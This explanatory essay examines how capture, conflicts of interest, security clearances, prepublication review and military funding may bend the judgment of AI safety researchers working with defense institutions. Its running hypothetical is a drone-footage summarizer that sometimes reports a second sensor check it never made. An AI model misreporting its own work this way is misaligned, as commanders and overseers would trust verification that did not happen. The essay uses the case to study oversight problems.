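# Capture, conflicts of interest and independence among AI safety researchers who work with defense institutions

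## What do capture, conflict of interest and independence mean for a researcher inside a defense institution?

AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail, mislead people or escape control, and how to prevent it. Some of them work for or with armed forces as officials, contractors, grantees or advisers, or as AI company employees with security clearances. Armed forces that buy AI systems need people who can find faults in them, and those people often cannot see the systems without the military's permission. This arrangement gives researchers access and some influence, but it also gives the sponsor (the institution that supplies the money, access or position) power over the people who judge its systems. Economists, political scientists and medical ethicists have studied this kind of power for decades. Most of their evidence comes from the United States, as does most of what is known about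 experts who work with defense institutions.

Suppose a safety researcher has a one-year contract with the US Department of Defense to test an AI system that summarizes drone footage for commanders. In some runs the system reports that it has checked a second sensor when it has not. She thinks the fault is serious, because a commander would mistake one doubtful sighting for two independent ones. The program office wants to field the system in the spring, when it will also decide whether to renew her contract.

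A researcher inside a defense institution has a conflict of interest even before she writes her report. The US Institute of Medicine's 2009 definition, which Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* reproduces, treats a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional judgment. Besides money, the Institute counted the wish for advancement or recognition, and favors to friends and colleagues, as secondary interests. The conflict exists whether or not the interest influences her judgment, as the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* explains.

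Bias is a distortion of judgment. If a researcher writes "minor" where she would have written "serious" for a client with no say over her contract renewal, her report is biased. Nobody can read the report she would have written for the other client, so even she can rarely tell from a single case whether she was biased. Capture is a gradual and sustained shift in an expert's or agency's judgment away from the public's interests and toward those of a body whose conduct or products they are responsible for judging. Five years of reports that consistently favor that body might reveal capture, but one lenient report would not. Critics confuse these terms when they treat a conflict of interest as proof of bias, and researchers do so when they offer their own honesty as proof that they have no conflict.

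### Where the idea of capture comes from

The theory of capture began with industries and the agencies that regulate them. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves, and that it works mainly for their benefit. In one of his examples, every American state limited the size and weight of trucks by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served a single railroad station carry 14,000 pounds, but allowed only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more stations and so competed with trains. Across the country, limits tended to be looser where the average rail haul was long, since trucks threatened the railroads less on those routes.

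Voters put up with such rules because producers are better organized than consumers. In ProMarket's (2021) summary of the argument, a small group of producers can coordinate, lobby and reward helpful politicians, sometimes with a job after office, while consumers are many, unorganized and poorly informed. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and a later assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses. Even so, the drone case has a similar imbalance. A handful of people in the program office have a deadline, a budget and good reason to read the researcher's report closely, while the people whom a mistaken strike would hit do not know that the report exists.

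Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars and journalists now allege capture far too easily. Those who allege it often cite an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would move toward the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted. Their own standard for capture has three parts, and the drone case gives an idea of how demanding it is.

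Someone alleging capture must first define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could prove wrong. An error rate that the program office wrote down before testing began is specific enough, but "safety" in general is not. The accuser must then show a shift away from that standard and toward the special interest, such as a series of reports in which the researcher excuses errors above the agreed rate. Finally, the accuser must show that the interested party intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the party benefited or had a motive is not enough. Evidence of intent and action might include an official telling the researcher that renewal depends on her tone, or moving the work to a friendlier tester.

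Outsiders can sometimes document the shift but seldom the intent. The American Psychological Association's dealings with the Pentagon over interrogation are unusual because investigators later obtained the correspondence. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard of proof will miss some real capture, but they defend it because they judge false alarms to be the more common error at present. Their judgment concerns civilian regulation, which leaves a long public record. Where secrecy hides both the tests and the sponsor's conduct, missed cases probably make up a larger share of the errors.

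They also insist that capture comes in degrees. In weak capture, the special interest reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In strong capture, the public would do better to abolish or replace the whole arrangement. Similarly, a tester who softens one finding in ten may still leave the Pentagon with safer systems than it would have with no tester, so evidence that sponsors sway safety researchers would not by itself show that they should all leave.

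### Capture without threats or payment

A sponsor may be able to influence researchers without pressuring them. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) asked why American bank regulators had so often sided with the banks before the crisis of 2007–2009, even though many of them seemed sincerely to believe that lighter rules served the public. He called influence that works through identity, status and relationships "cultural capture". People are readier to adopt a view when it comes from someone they consider part of their own group, someone they admire, or someone they see regularly.

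The evidence for this comes mostly from experiments in psychology and economics. Trainees in a Swiss military program for officers trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. In a bargaining game, players received better offers if the experimenters had labeled them "stars" after a trivia quiz, even though the labels were effectively random. Outside the laboratory, a supermarket cashier's speed depended on the speed of the cashiers directly behind her, who could see her work. This effect did not appear among cashiers whose shifts rarely overlapped.

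Kwak expected cultural capture to be strongest where regulators and the industry resemble each other and share social ties, where the industry has high status and a purpose that regulators can adopt, and where the issues are technically complex. A safety team inside a defense program would often meet those conditions. A researcher can sincerely share the purpose of national defense. The tests are technical enough that two competent people can disagree about how serious a fault is, and when the merits are hard to judge, people rely on how much they trust the person making the argument.

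All this makes cultural capture plausible in defense work but falls well short of showing how much of it there is. None of those experiments had experts judging a sponsor's product. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of his paper was telling cultural capture apart from ideology. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that it is hard to identify in data because every regulatory decision has several sufficient explanations. Carpenter and Moss don't lower their standard for cultural capture. They would call a shift in beliefs capture only if it harmed the public and came from deliberate efforts by the firms that gained. A researcher who drifts toward her sponsor's view over two years of shared lunches would not meet that test, even though her judgment had changed, because nobody set out to change it. The broader definition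 of capture, as a steady bending of judgment, covers her case, but it also makes capture easier to allege and harder to refute.

### Where the theory fits badly

A researcher inside a defense institution has no regulatory power, and the program office may field a system over her objection. But a sponsor can influence her judgment, and through it what commanders, Congress and the public learn. The economist Luigi Zingales has argued that people without regulatory power are open to the same pressures as regulators, using his own profession as the example. Chicago Booth's *Preventing Economists' Capture* lists what he thinks academic economists and regulators have in common. They need data that companies or governments control, so they also need a reputation for treating their sources nicely. Their audience outside universities is business people and officials, and the best outside jobs go to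 those who suit that audience. An AI safety researcher who needs access to a military system is in much the same position.

The comparison with a bank also fails in a more serious way. A bank's profit is a private interest, whereas the Pentagon is a public body under elected leaders, and defending the country is a public good. Delay can also lead to deaths. If the program office replies that the system, even with the sensor fault, makes fewer mistakes than a tired human analyst, it may be right, and a researcher who comes to agree may have learned something. Her agreement with the sponsor therefore doesn't prove that she has been captured, nor does it if she already held the sponsor's views when she arrived, which may be why she took the job.

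Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggested identifying the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That helps a little, but while Congress can order that someone test a weapon, a statute will rarely settle how many false sensor reports are too many. It probably helps more to distinguish the competing interests within the Pentagon. The program office wants to meet its delivery date, while the unit that will use the system wants it to work. A researcher who sides with the office against the users has moved toward a narrow interest, even though both belong to the same department. The best way to detect this is to compare her conclusions with those of equally competent people who saw the same evidence and did not need the office's goodwill.

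### What each kind of embedded researcher depends on

An embedded researcher is one whose pay, access or position depends on a defense institution. This dependence takes several forms, and what the researcher could lose differs a good deal between them.

| Form | What the researcher relies on | What the sponsor can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Government salary, rank, usually a clearance | Assignments, promotion, the clearance |
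| Contractor | A contract for stated work, plus access to the system | Renewal, later contracts, access |
| Grantee | Research money, usually through a university or nonprofit | The next grant, though seldom the job |
| Adviser | A seat on a board or panel, briefings, standing | The seat, invitations, information |
| Staff of a federally funded research center | Salary from a center that lives on a long-term government agreement | The center's projects and budget, access |
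| Cleared company employee | Salary and often shares from the company, a clearance from the government | The clearance, the company's contract |

A federally funded research center is an organization that a university, nonprofit or company runs for a government agency; the RAND Corporation runs several, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory. Its staff are somewhat independent of any one program office, but the center as a whole may have no other comparable customer. A tenured grantee has the most freedom, since losing a grant ends a project but not the salary. A company employee with a security clearance answers both to her employer, which wants the sale, and to the government, which can revoke the clearance that her next job may also depend on. Advisers often look independent because they have little money at stake, but the position mostly offers status and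 relationships, which are the channels of capture that Kwak describes.

### A simple rule for when a researcher speaks

These dependences feed into a rough decision rule. A researcher speaks when

V > p × L

where V is the value she puts on speaking, p is the chance that speaking will cost her access or funds, and L is the size of that loss to her. (Strictly, p is the added chance, because the contract might have ended anyway.) Put the loss of the contract at 100 units and the chance at 20 percent. The expected loss is 20, so she reports the fault if doing so is worth more than 20 to her. If the Pentagon supplies only a tenth of her income, L might fall to 10 and the bar to 2.

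A researcher is independent, in this sense, if she can reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion without risking a loss large enough to deter her. She can be independent and still have conflicts of interest. For example, a grantee with ten funders has a conflict of interest involving each of them, but may still be able to publish a conclusion that offends any one.

Under this rule, the sponsor never has to punish anybody if the expected loss is high enough to keep everyone quiet, so a record without reprisals is consistent with both perfect freedom and complete deterrence. L also includes unselfish losses. A researcher who cares only about safety will count the later systems that she could no longer fix from outside, so she will need a stronger reason to speak. Sometimes she will be right to keep quiet about a small fault for that reason, but she can justify silence about the next fault,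 and about larger ones, in the same way.

The rule also treats V as fixed, but V depends on what she believes. Suppose preventing the harm is worth 200 units to her and she is 50 percent sure that the fault is real and serious. V is then 100, which is above the bar of 20, so she speaks. After six months among colleagues who regard the fault as a quirk of the test rig, she is 8 percent sure, so V falls to 16 and she stays silent. Neither p nor L has changed, nobody has threatened her, and she would sincerely say that she reports every serious fault she finds. Her colleagues may have had good evidence about the rig, or she may have adopted their view just by spending time with them. An outsider who checked the terms of her contract could not tell which.

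Keeping silent can also change what a person believes. Kwak draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done. A regulator who thinks that banks harm consumers will feel strain each time she sides with a bank, and she can relieve it by deciding that free markets help consumers. A researcher who let one fault pass has a similar motive to conclude that it was never serious. Kwak considers cultural capture harder to guard against than the ordinary kind because a better offer would win over someone who sides with an interest group for gain, but not someone who believes the group is right.

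In other cases V never exists, because nobody looks for the fault. Companies that share data often keep the right, openly or tacitly, to stop publication of damaging results. Zingales, in the Chicago Booth article, says that researchers who know this do not look where problems might arise. He compares the resulting literature to a series of coin flips in which only the tails are published. A reader who does not know how many flips there were can infer very little from the tails. He also says that if business and government give the most attention to work that suits them, the most prominent researchers will tend to be the ones whose work suits them, even if all of them are honest and nobody changes their mind.

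Zingales calls awareness of the risk the first line of defense, necessary but perhaps not sufficient. He describes a European Central Bank official who monitored markets during the 2010 Greek debt crisis and knew that some of the traders he spoke to stood to gain by exaggerating the danger of a default. The official said he tried to correct for their bias every day but did not know whether he fully succeeded.

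## What does a security clearance do to a researcher's judgment and freedom to speak?

So far the researcher in the drone case has risked only a contract. If the footage or the system is classified, she also needs a security clearance, which is a government's revocable permission to receive secret information. The clearance limits what she may publish for the rest of her life, and it may change how much weight she gives to the views of people who don't have one. Courts have set out the legal limits in detail, but there is much less evidence about the effect on judgment.

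### What she signs

US officials classify information by how much they expect its release to damage national security. They mark it Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Information from intelligence sources or methods may also be labeled sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which brings tighter controls. Drone footage gathered for intelligence could be labeled SCI.

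Anyone who receives access to classified information signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement, and promises never to share that information without verifying that the recipient may have it. The form applied to nearly 5 million people when the government revised it in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. People who need access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) also sign Form 4414, which requires them to submit for review any writing, even a novel, that describes SCI or that they have reason to believe draws on it. Both agreements still apply after the job ends.

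The Pentagon adds a broader duty, as Judge Niemeyer explained in *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021). Current and former employees, contractors and service members who have had access to the department's information must submit "official" information for review before they release it, if it relates to military matters, national security or any other subject of significant concern to the department. Official information includes anything they learned through their duties. The department advises authors to submit papers and articles at least 10 working days before publication, and books at least 30.

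The reviewers look for classified and export-controlled information, and for unclassified details that could together expose a secret. An author who disagrees with their decision can appeal to other officials in the department and can challenge it in court. So the drone researcher can describe the sensor fault to cleared officials who need to know about it, but she must ask permission before describing it at a conference.

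### How the courts have treated prepublication review

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. He later published *Decent Interval*, a book about CIA activities in South Vietnam, without submitting the manuscript to the agency. The government conceded, for the purposes of its lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), six U.S. Supreme Court justices nevertheless awarded the government all his profits from the book. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

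The majority held that Snepp had broken his duty by skipping the review, whatever the book contained. It reasoned that a former officer who relies on his own judgment may reveal a detail whose importance only the agency can recognize. The CIA's director had testified that some sources had stopped working with the agency because of such books. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that a book without secrets had not harmed the interest the agreement protected and that no statute authorized the seizure.

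Most safety researchers earn nothing from their papers, so losing profits wouldn't frighten them. But the courts also ordered Snepp to submit his future writings for review, and a researcher who skipped review could lose her clearance.

In 2019 five former employees of national security agencies asked the courts to strike down the prepublication review rules of the CIA, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They argued that the rules were vague, far too broad and set no firm deadlines. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in 2021. Judge Niemeyer, who wrote the opinion, compared review to a funnel in which agencies take in a broad range of writing and remove only a narrow part of it. He held that the plaintiffs had given up their right to challenge the duty to submit their writing when they signed agreements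 to do so, and that the rules were a reasonable way to protect secrets. The case was harder to win because the plaintiffs challenged the whole system instead of a decision about one book. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in May 2022, according to *Edgar v. Haines*, published by the Knight Institute, which helped bring the lawsuit.

The same judges had to decide whether the five plaintiffs had suffered enough harm to sue, and they found that review could plausibly deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking. The plaintiffs' accounts, which no trial tested, suggest how. Timothy Edgar, a former intelligence official, thought that some cuts to his book covered facts that were already widely discussed. He accepted them because he wanted to publish on time and stay on good terms with the reviewers. Richard Immerman contested his cuts, and his book came out with about 80 percent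 of the deleted material restored. Mark Fallon, who had worked for the Pentagon, waited about seven months for a decision on his book and later turned down invitations to write articles.

Plaintiffs in a lawsuit are likely to have had worse experiences than most authors, so their accounts don't show how often reviewers cut too much. But Immerman's appeal suggests that reviewers' first decisions can be far too strict. Edgar's reason for not appealing fits the decision rule from the previous section, because he valued the reviewers' goodwill more than the few sentences. A researcher who will need the same office to approve her next ten papers has even more reason to accept a questionable cut.

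### Which sentences could the drone researcher publish?

Suppose she leaves the project and writes a paper about the fault. Any publication clause in her contract is a separate matter. The outcomes below are estimates, because they would depend on the program's classification guide, where officials list which facts about the system are secret.

| Sentence in the draft | Likely outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
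| "AI systems sometimes report checks that they have not made." | She can publish it | The point is general and she can support it from public research |
| "We found the fault in 12 of 200 runs of a public model, using commercial footage." | She can probably publish it | The data are public, though reviewers may ask whether the test points to the military system |
| "The Pentagon is testing a system that summarizes drone footage." | It depends on what the Pentagon has announced | Her statement could confirm a program that officials have not acknowledged |
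| "That system claimed a sensor check it had not made in 9 percent of runs." | Reviewers would probably remove it | It describes a weakness of a military system |
| "The fault appears when the infrared feed drops out for two seconds." | Reviewers would almost certainly remove it | An enemy could cause the fault on purpose |
| "The program office knew about the fault before it fielded the system." | She and the reviewers would probably disagree | The 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify facts to hide errors, but the sentence also confirms the weakness |

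The Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review would handle her paper. Its staff may not know which details an enemy could use, so they can consult the office that runs the program. People in that office may know best what would be dangerous to reveal, but they may also be advising on which sentences to remove from a paper that threatens their delivery date.

Reviewers could also object to two sentences that are harmless separately but reveal a secret together. If a researcher writes that a public model fails when its infrared feed drops out, and elsewhere that the Pentagon's system uses the same model, a reader can work out that the Pentagon's system has this fault. She could keep the experiment and drop the reference to the Pentagon. The paper would then help other researchers look for the fault, but Congress and the public would not learn that it affects a system in use.

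She may also be less free to speak than a colleague who has never held a clearance. The plaintiffs in the Edgar case complained that reviewers cut facts that were already public. Niemeyer answered that when a former official repeats such a fact, readers may take it as confirmation. If a newspaper had reported the 9 percent figure, she would have to ask permission before citing it, even though her colleague could cite it right away.

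### Losing the clearance

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, is the best-known scientist to lose his clearance after giving unwelcome advice. In 1949 he chaired the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission's general manager sent him charges that included this opposition and his past ties to Communists. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-member board found him loyal but recommended, two to one, against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing.

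The commissioners confirmed the result by four votes to one, a day before the clearance would have expired. The majority denied that his views on the bomb had counted, and relied on his associations and on lies he had admitted telling security officers. Other members of his committee had given the same advice and kept their clearances, so the advice alone was not enough to cost a scientist his access. But the commission had known most of his history when it cleared him in 1947, and the quarrel over the bomb seems to have given his opponents a reason to reopen the file. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair.

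Someone who loses a clearance today can expect little help from a judge. Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a submarine refit base in Washington State when the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (Blackmun, 1988) that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review whether he was a security risk. The board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied him one and whether he could have moved to another post.

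Officials often cite *Egan* as proof that the president has almost unchecked power over secrets. Fisher (2009), writing for the Law Library of Congress, argued in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that the case was originally decided on the narrower question of what Congress intended when it gave the board its powers. Judges still defer heavily to the executive branch on clearances. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit appeals court rejected a suit by a former Department of Homeland Security employee who said the department had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026).

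These limits have mattered more since 2025 because the Trump administration has revoked clearances in groups. In March 2025 it announced revocations for nearly 20 people, including former president Joe Biden. In August it named 37 more, mostly current and former national security officials. The New York Times reported that the 37 included Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's chief data scientist and an artificial intelligence expert.

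Harry Hannah, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, was also on the August list. He recalled in *Purged by Tweet* (The Steady State and Hannah, 2026) that he learned this from a friend's email and never received a specific allegation. The friend immediately wondered whether Hannah's writings were the reason. Hannah believes the administration wanted to frighten people still serving into silence. He cannot know what officials intended, but his friend's guess suggests that colleagues may start to watch what they write even if nobody tells them to.

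Frank Kendall's case is closer to the drone researcher's, because he had criticized a particular aircraft. Kendall, who was secretary of the Air Force until January 2025, told The New York Times in July 2026 that a jet from Qatar, which President Trump was using as Air Force One, lacked some security and communications features because there had been no time to make the normal modifications. On August 7 the Pentagon announced on social media that it had revoked his clearance for giving classified information to a news outlet, according to Military Times' *Pentagon revokes security clearance from Biden’s Air Force secretary* (2026). Kendall said he could not imagine what the information was. The Air Force had itself acknowledged leaving out several complex modifications, according to CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief*.

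Kendall's lawyer said that the Pentagon had not specified what his client disclosed, and that Kendall would join a larger lawsuit over clearance revocations, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). If Kendall did reveal a secret, the Pentagon enforced an ordinary rule, but outsiders can't check because the evidence would itself be secret. Cleared engineers who want to criticize a system can't learn from the case which of his remarks broke the rule, so the cautious ones will probably avoid making any like them.

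The lawyer, Mark Zaid, had lost his own clearance in the March 2025 order. He had represented government whistleblowers, including the intelligence official who filed a 2019 complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine's president (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Judge Amir Ali called the revocation "retribution" for Zaid's choice of clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025), and ordered the government to restore his access. The government restored it in January 2026 but also appealed the ruling.

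Revocations have also affected critics' employers. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims that fraud decided the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked, and he resigned a week later. Other orders suspended the clearances of lawyers at firms that had opposed Trump or had ties to people who investigated him. District judges blocked the orders against all four firms that sued (Associated Press, *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them*, 2026). Other large firms settled in advance and promised free legal work worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

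The appeals court in Washington heard the Zaid and law firm cases together in May 2026 and did not say when it would rule. A government lawyer argued that judges could not review a revocation even if the president had based it on someone's race or religion, or on their refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, as Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*. A judge asked about a future president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer with a Republican client, and the government lawyer said the only remedies were impeachment, elections and new laws, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. Zaid's lawyer replied that judges could step in because the president had decided the outcome himself and agencies had skipped their normal procedures. He said the missing steps included notice, an investigation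 and any chance to appeal, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*.

If the government wins, a researcher who loses her clearance for criticizing a system will have almost no legal remedy. Even if Zaid wins, she may need months and a good lawyer to get it back. In both cases, the clearance gives her more to lose by speaking. In the earlier example, she risked a 20 percent chance of losing a contract worth 100 units, so she spoke only if doing so was worth more than 20. Suppose the clearance, with all the later jobs that require it, is worth 500 units to her, and public criticism adds a 4 percent chance of losing it. Her expected loss rises by another 20 units, so she now speaks only if doing so is worth more than 40. An AI company with many cleared employees would have to consider the risk to their clearances too, and might restrain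 a critical employee before any official complained.

### What access may do to judgment

A clearance could also affect a researcher who doesn't want to publish. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had held very high clearances as a Pentagon official, warned Henry Kissinger of this effect in December 1968. Kissinger was about to become Richard Nixon's national security adviser and receive a set of clearances above Top Secret. Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, recalled the warning in his memoir *Secrets* (2002).

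Ellsberg told him that he would first feel exhilarated by having so much hidden information. Almost immediately he would feel like a fool for having spent years writing about presidents' decisions without knowing this material existed, and for never noticing that some of his colleagues had it. That feeling would last about two weeks. Then he would get used to the daily secret reports, forget what it was like to work without them and start to think everyone else was a fool.

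Ellsberg thought Kissinger would need two or three years to find out how often the secret reports were wrong or incomplete. In the meantime, Kissinger would find it very hard to learn from anyone without a clearance, because he would keep wondering whether their advice would be the same if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg expected this to become so tiring that Kissinger would eventually stop listening. Since Kissinger would also have to hide what he knew, he would think mainly about what he wanted outsiders to believe.

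Ellsberg's account is personal testimony. He published it 34 years after the conversation, when he was famous for having broken with official secrecy. He generalized from his own career and did not compare people who received clearances with similar people who did not. Still, he was describing a mistake he thought he had made himself, and he gave a specific reason for it that others can test.

Experiments support one part of Ellsberg's account. In *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), Travers, Van Boven and Judd asked people to judge information about US foreign policy. In one experiment, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when recommending a decision. In another, they rated the same National Security Council document more highly when the researchers presented it as secret. Participants also judged decisions more favorably when they were based on secret information.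 But these were lay people who read a few pages, and a professional who handles secret reports every day might learn to discount the secrecy label, as Ellsberg said he eventually did.

A similar bias could seriously mislead a safety researcher. Suppose a classified test of the drone system finds no false sensor reports in 40 runs, while a public study of the same underlying model finds 120 in 4,000 comparable runs, a rate of 3 percent. If that is the true rate, a 40-run test will still find none about 30 percent of the time (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30), so the classified result is weak evidence against the public one. If the researcher trusts it more because it is secret, she may tell the program office that the fault does not exist.

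Secrecy also restricts whom she can ask. Hundreds of people can criticize the public study, but perhaps a dozen are cleared to see the classified test, and most of them may work for the program. Kwak's account of cultural capture, in which people adopt the views of those they admire or see regularly, applies more strongly when the law forbids her to discuss the evidence with anyone else. Those colleagues may also expect loyalty. Ellsberg, in *Secrecy & Whistleblowing*, recalled that powerful men did not confide in an adviser who might ever challenge their policies in public. He called this silence, kept to preserve influence, the insider's sacred code and said that he had lived by it for a decade.

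### Why access can still be worth having

People without a clearance are sometimes wrong because they lack secret information. In the late 1950s, American analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. A US intelligence estimate of September 1961, which drew on satellite photographs, put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. A cleared adviser was right, on that question, to stop listening to people who argued from the old figures.

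Outsiders can make similar mistakes about a military AI system. A critic might assume that the drone system selects targets when it only writes summaries, or might not know that an analyst checks the original footage before anyone acts. A researcher who tells her sponsor that the critic is wrong is using her access well, even if she may not be able to explain the error in public. But knowing how the military uses the drone system does not make her a better judge of how often the underlying model invents a sensor check, just as the missile figures did not make her counterpart in 1961 a better judge of Soviet politics. A cleared researcher has good reason to discount an outsider's view only when the secret facts bear on it.

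Much AI safety research needs no classified information. Researchers can use public models and public data to study why a model reports work it has not done, and they can publish the tests for others to repeat. The second sentence in the drone researcher's draft rests on such an experiment. Colleagues without clearances can do that work without submitting anything to the Pentagon, and officials cannot pressure them by threatening to revoke a clearance. But only someone who accepts a clearance and its restrictions can find out whether the military has changed the model since, or how it behaves with secret sensors.

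## Does military money change what researchers study and conclude?

Researchers without access to classified information can still depend on the Pentagon for their salaries. Military money could affect their work when they choose a question, word their conclusions, ask for permission to publish, or near a decision on renewing their funding. Studies of military funding mostly concern the choice of questions. The best evidence on conclusions comes from medical research funded by drug companies. There is little evidence on publication and renewal, so much of the discussion of those two stages relies on contract terms, interviews and calculations.

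### Which questions the Pentagon pays for

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined what the Pentagon asks academics to study. They downloaded 46,175 calls for research proposals from the US government's public grants database, kept the 9,292 that came from the Department of Defense, and ended up with 7,187 PDF documents from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search the documents, find programs that the Pentagon reissued from year to year, and sort passages into 40 topics, then read selected calls closely. They present their findings as indicative, so readers can't learn from the paper what share of the calls mention weapons.

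Their main finding concerns "basic research", which the Pentagon defines as study aimed at greater knowledge without specific applications in mind. Many academics who would refuse to work on weapons accept money for basic research. But the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a Pentagon program for university professors, quotes that definition and invites "blue sky" ideas, yet requires that the work relate to long-term national security needs. Its stated aims include new military capabilities and students trained for the defense workforce. The fellowship's neuroscience topic also changed. In 2016 it included devices that connect brains to machines, partly to help people recover from brain injuries. In later calls, such devices were meant to connect soldiers with AI systems.

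Widder and colleagues also describe a pattern they name "one small problem". In a funding call, the funder praises a method, identifies something that keeps it from working in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix that. In a 2021 call, for example, the funder credited reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial and reward, with dramatic success at chess and Go but doubted that it would work on practical problems.

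This pattern matters for safety researchers because they look for faults. If a researcher finds that a system invents sensor checks, the Pentagon may well pay her to fix that. It seems less likely to pay her to ask whether commanders should rely on machine-written summaries at all. This is a guess based on the pattern, because nobody counted how many funding calls invited each kind of question. If it is right, a researcher could report every fault honestly for ten years and never work on the question the public would most want answered.

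The same documents contain evidence that the Pentagon does not simply dictate what academics study. Calls from 2017 and 2018 complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and several barred applicants from using it. The Pentagon was then more skeptical of deep learning than much of the field was. Other methods appeared in the calls shortly after they became fashionable at universities, which suggests that officials were following academics. Widder and colleagues therefore describe a "mutual enlistment" in which each side shapes the other's agenda. This mutual influence makes capture harder to establish by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence that the interested party pushed for the shift.

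A call for proposals also shows only what officials hoped to fund. A professor may describe her existing project in military terms, win the grant and continue the project unchanged. To find out whether the money changes research, someone would have to compare what applicants who narrowly won and narrowly lost published over the next several years. Widder and colleagues didn't attempt this. They write as critics of American militarism, and one of them, Gururaja, acknowledges that military funding partly supports his work, though not this project. His case shows that a grantee can publish a conclusion his sponsor would dislike, but it doesn't show how many others decide not to.

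### How much money is involved

How strongly these calls attract researchers depends on how much money they offer, and the most quoted figures are easy to misread. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, counted federal contracts whose descriptions mentioned artificial intelligence. The potential value of the Pentagon's contracts rose from $269 million, for about five years up to August 2022, to $4.323 billion a year later.

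Potential value is the most that the government could spend if it used every option in a contract. Most of the increase came from 226 new contracts with a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million each, to which the government had not yet committed any money. Together those ceilings come to $4.14 billion, about nine tenths of the potential value across the whole government in the later period. Time reported that the amount the Pentagon had actually committed to AI contracts rose from $190 million to $557 million. That is roughly a threefold rise, compared with a sixteenfold rise in potential value.

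The gap has persisted as the sums have grown. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, put the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent of the federal total, though the whole government had committed only $7.2 billion. The Pentagon is by far the largest federal buyer of AI, and a researcher who wants to study how the government uses the technology will find few other federal customers. But both analyses cover contracts, which go mostly to companies, and leave out the grants that support most university research. Neither separates out spending on safety work, so the figures don't show that the military money available to academic safety researchers has grown sixteenfold.

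### Do sponsors get the conclusions they want?

The "funding effect" is the tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies do. The closest evidence on military funding comes from think tanks. The Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (2023) examined the donors of leading American foreign policy think tanks. Of the 27 whose donors it could identify, 21 had money from the Pentagon or its contractors. In press articles about American arms and the war in Ukraine, 85 percent of think tank mentions were of institutes with defense industry backing, seven times as many as were of institutes that took no such money.

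The second number partly reflects the sizes of the two groups. Of the 27 institutes, 21 had defense money and six did not, so the group with defense money would have received 3.5 times as many mentions even if journalists had mentioned every institute equally often. The actual ratio was about twice that. Large, famous institutes probably attract both more reporters and more donors, which could explain some or all of the remaining difference.

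The Quincy Institute also read recent publications on Ukraine and found that institutes with defense money often recommended policies that would benefit the arms industry. It says it found a correlation and did not try to establish a cause. A scholar who already favors a strong military may choose to work at an institute that arms makers like to support, and many people without any such donor also wanted to arm Ukraine. The Quincy Institute itself campaigns against what it considers an overly militarized foreign policy, and it has its own donors.

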